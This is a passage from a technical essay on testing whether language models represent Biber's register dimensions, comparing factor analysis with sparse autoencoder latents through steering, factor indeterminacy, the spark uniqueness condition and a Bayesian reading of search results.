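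Before testing this, a researcher needs to know that the model's behaviour follows the register. The raw probability of a sentence is a poor guide. Futrell and Mahowald note that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical *Snails died the old* a higher probability than *The ancient crustaceans expired* because its words are more common. Researchers usually solve this by comparing two options in the same place, such as *is* and *are* after *The keys to the cabinet*. For register, one could compare the probabilities of *couldn't* and *could not* after a casual opening and after an academic one.

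The researcher then steers the model and checks which linguistic features account for any change in the dimension score, as with the slang latents. If only contractions rise, the latent controls contractions rather than involvement. If questions, omitted *that* and second-person pronouns also rise, in roughly the proportions found in human texts, the linguistic features probably have a common cause in the model. Steering also distinguishes a model that has no mechanism for the dimension from one that represents it as a continuous quantity. In the second case, a small set of directions should move all the linguistic features together, even if no single latent does.

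Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may have several routes to the same output, so removing one it normally uses might have no visible effect. Correlations can also suggest a role that a latent doesn't have, as with the plural latents that had no effect on the verb. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found similar cases in models of simple artificial languages. A latent could therefore match a category perfectly even if the model has no single mechanism for that category.

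This explanation is also the easiest to misuse. Nobody can search every layer with every method, so a researcher could blame any failure on the lack of a mechanism. To prevent this, the researcher should decide in advance which layers, SAEs and interventions to try, and how large an effect would count as success. If all of them fail while the behavioural test succeeds, the explanation has some support.

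### Factor analysis and SAEs compared

Many of these difficulties arise because factor analysis and SAEs both describe data as weighted sums of hidden quantities, and neither method has a unique solution.

| | Factor analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Rates of 67 linguistic features in each text | Hundreds or thousands of activations for each token |
| Hidden quantities | A few factors | Thousands or millions of latents |
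| Active at once | All of them | A small number |
| Goal | Reproduce the correlations between features | Reproduce each activation |
| What is left over | A separate remainder for each feature, uncorrelated with the others | The reconstruction error |
| Main reasons for multiple solutions | Rotation, undetermined factor values | Different sets of latents, different combinations of the same latents |

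Rotation is the best-known problem with factor analysis, but there is a deeper one. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, explains that even with fixed loadings, the data don't determine each text's position on a factor. For a single factor $F$, every possible solution has the form

$$F = \hat{F} + u$$

where $\hat{F}$ is the best estimate from the observed features and $u$ is anything that is uncorrelated with those features and has the right variance. If $R$ is the correlation between $F$ and $\hat{F}$, two equally valid versions of the factor can correlate with each other as weakly as

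$$2R^2 - 1$$

In Johnson's example, four test questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which give an $R^2$ of 0.74, so two versions of the factor might correlate at only 0.48. Collecting more texts doesn't help, because the problem would remain even if we knew the population perfectly. Adding features can help, but Johnson notes that it may also change what the factor represents.

Biber's dimension scores avoid the ambiguity because they are sums of observed rates, but each score is only an estimate of the factor behind it. If a dimension had four features that all loaded at 0.6, a latent that tracked the underlying factor perfectly would correlate with the dimension score at only $R = 0.83$. With 20 such features, the correlation would be 0.96. A researcher should therefore expect lower correlations for dimensions with few features, such as Dimension 2, even if the latent is perfect.

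For SAEs, *Aligned Training* (2026) lists some of the ways in which two solutions can differ. Reordering the latents or rescaling them is harmless. Differences in their directions matter more, and so do different combinations of the same directions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition that rules out the latter. The spark of a set of directions is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. If at most $m$ latents fire at once, the combination is unique whenever

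$$\text{spark} > 2m$$

If two different combinations of $m$ latents gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give zero, so some set of at most $2m$ directions would be linearly dependent.

The directions $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ from the chemistry example have a spark of 3, so the combination is unique when only one latent is active. If two can be active, an SAE could represent a chemistry paper either by the third direction alone or by the first two together. Real SAEs leave a reconstruction error, so more combinations can fit. Nelson and colleagues prove that even with a fixed set of directions, two encoders can be equally accurate and activate different latents. They also show that the solution is nearly unique if the directions that fire together are distinct enough, and that researchers can measure this in a trained SAE.

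Sparsity can also determine the rotation in factor analysis. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that principal component analysis followed by Varimax, a common type of rotation, can recover the true factors if they are sparse, meaning that most texts score near zero and a few score far from it. Promax, which Biber used, starts from a Varimax rotation. But Dimension 1 doesn't look sparse, because registers are spread along its whole length. Training an SAE for sparsity could therefore keep it from learning Dimension 1, even if the model represents it.

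For these reasons, a match is more informative than a mismatch. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack a direction for academic prose. If it has one, the search finds a matching latent only 40% of the time, because the SAE might have settled on another solution. If it doesn't, the search still finds a match 2% of the time. A match then raises the probability that the model has the direction from 50% to 95%, while a mismatch lowers it only to 38%. These figures are invented, but the imbalance holds as long as false matches are rare. Searching thousands of latents, or a confound such as topic, can make false matches common. If the search found a match 20% of the time when the model had no such direction, a match would raise the probability only to 67%.
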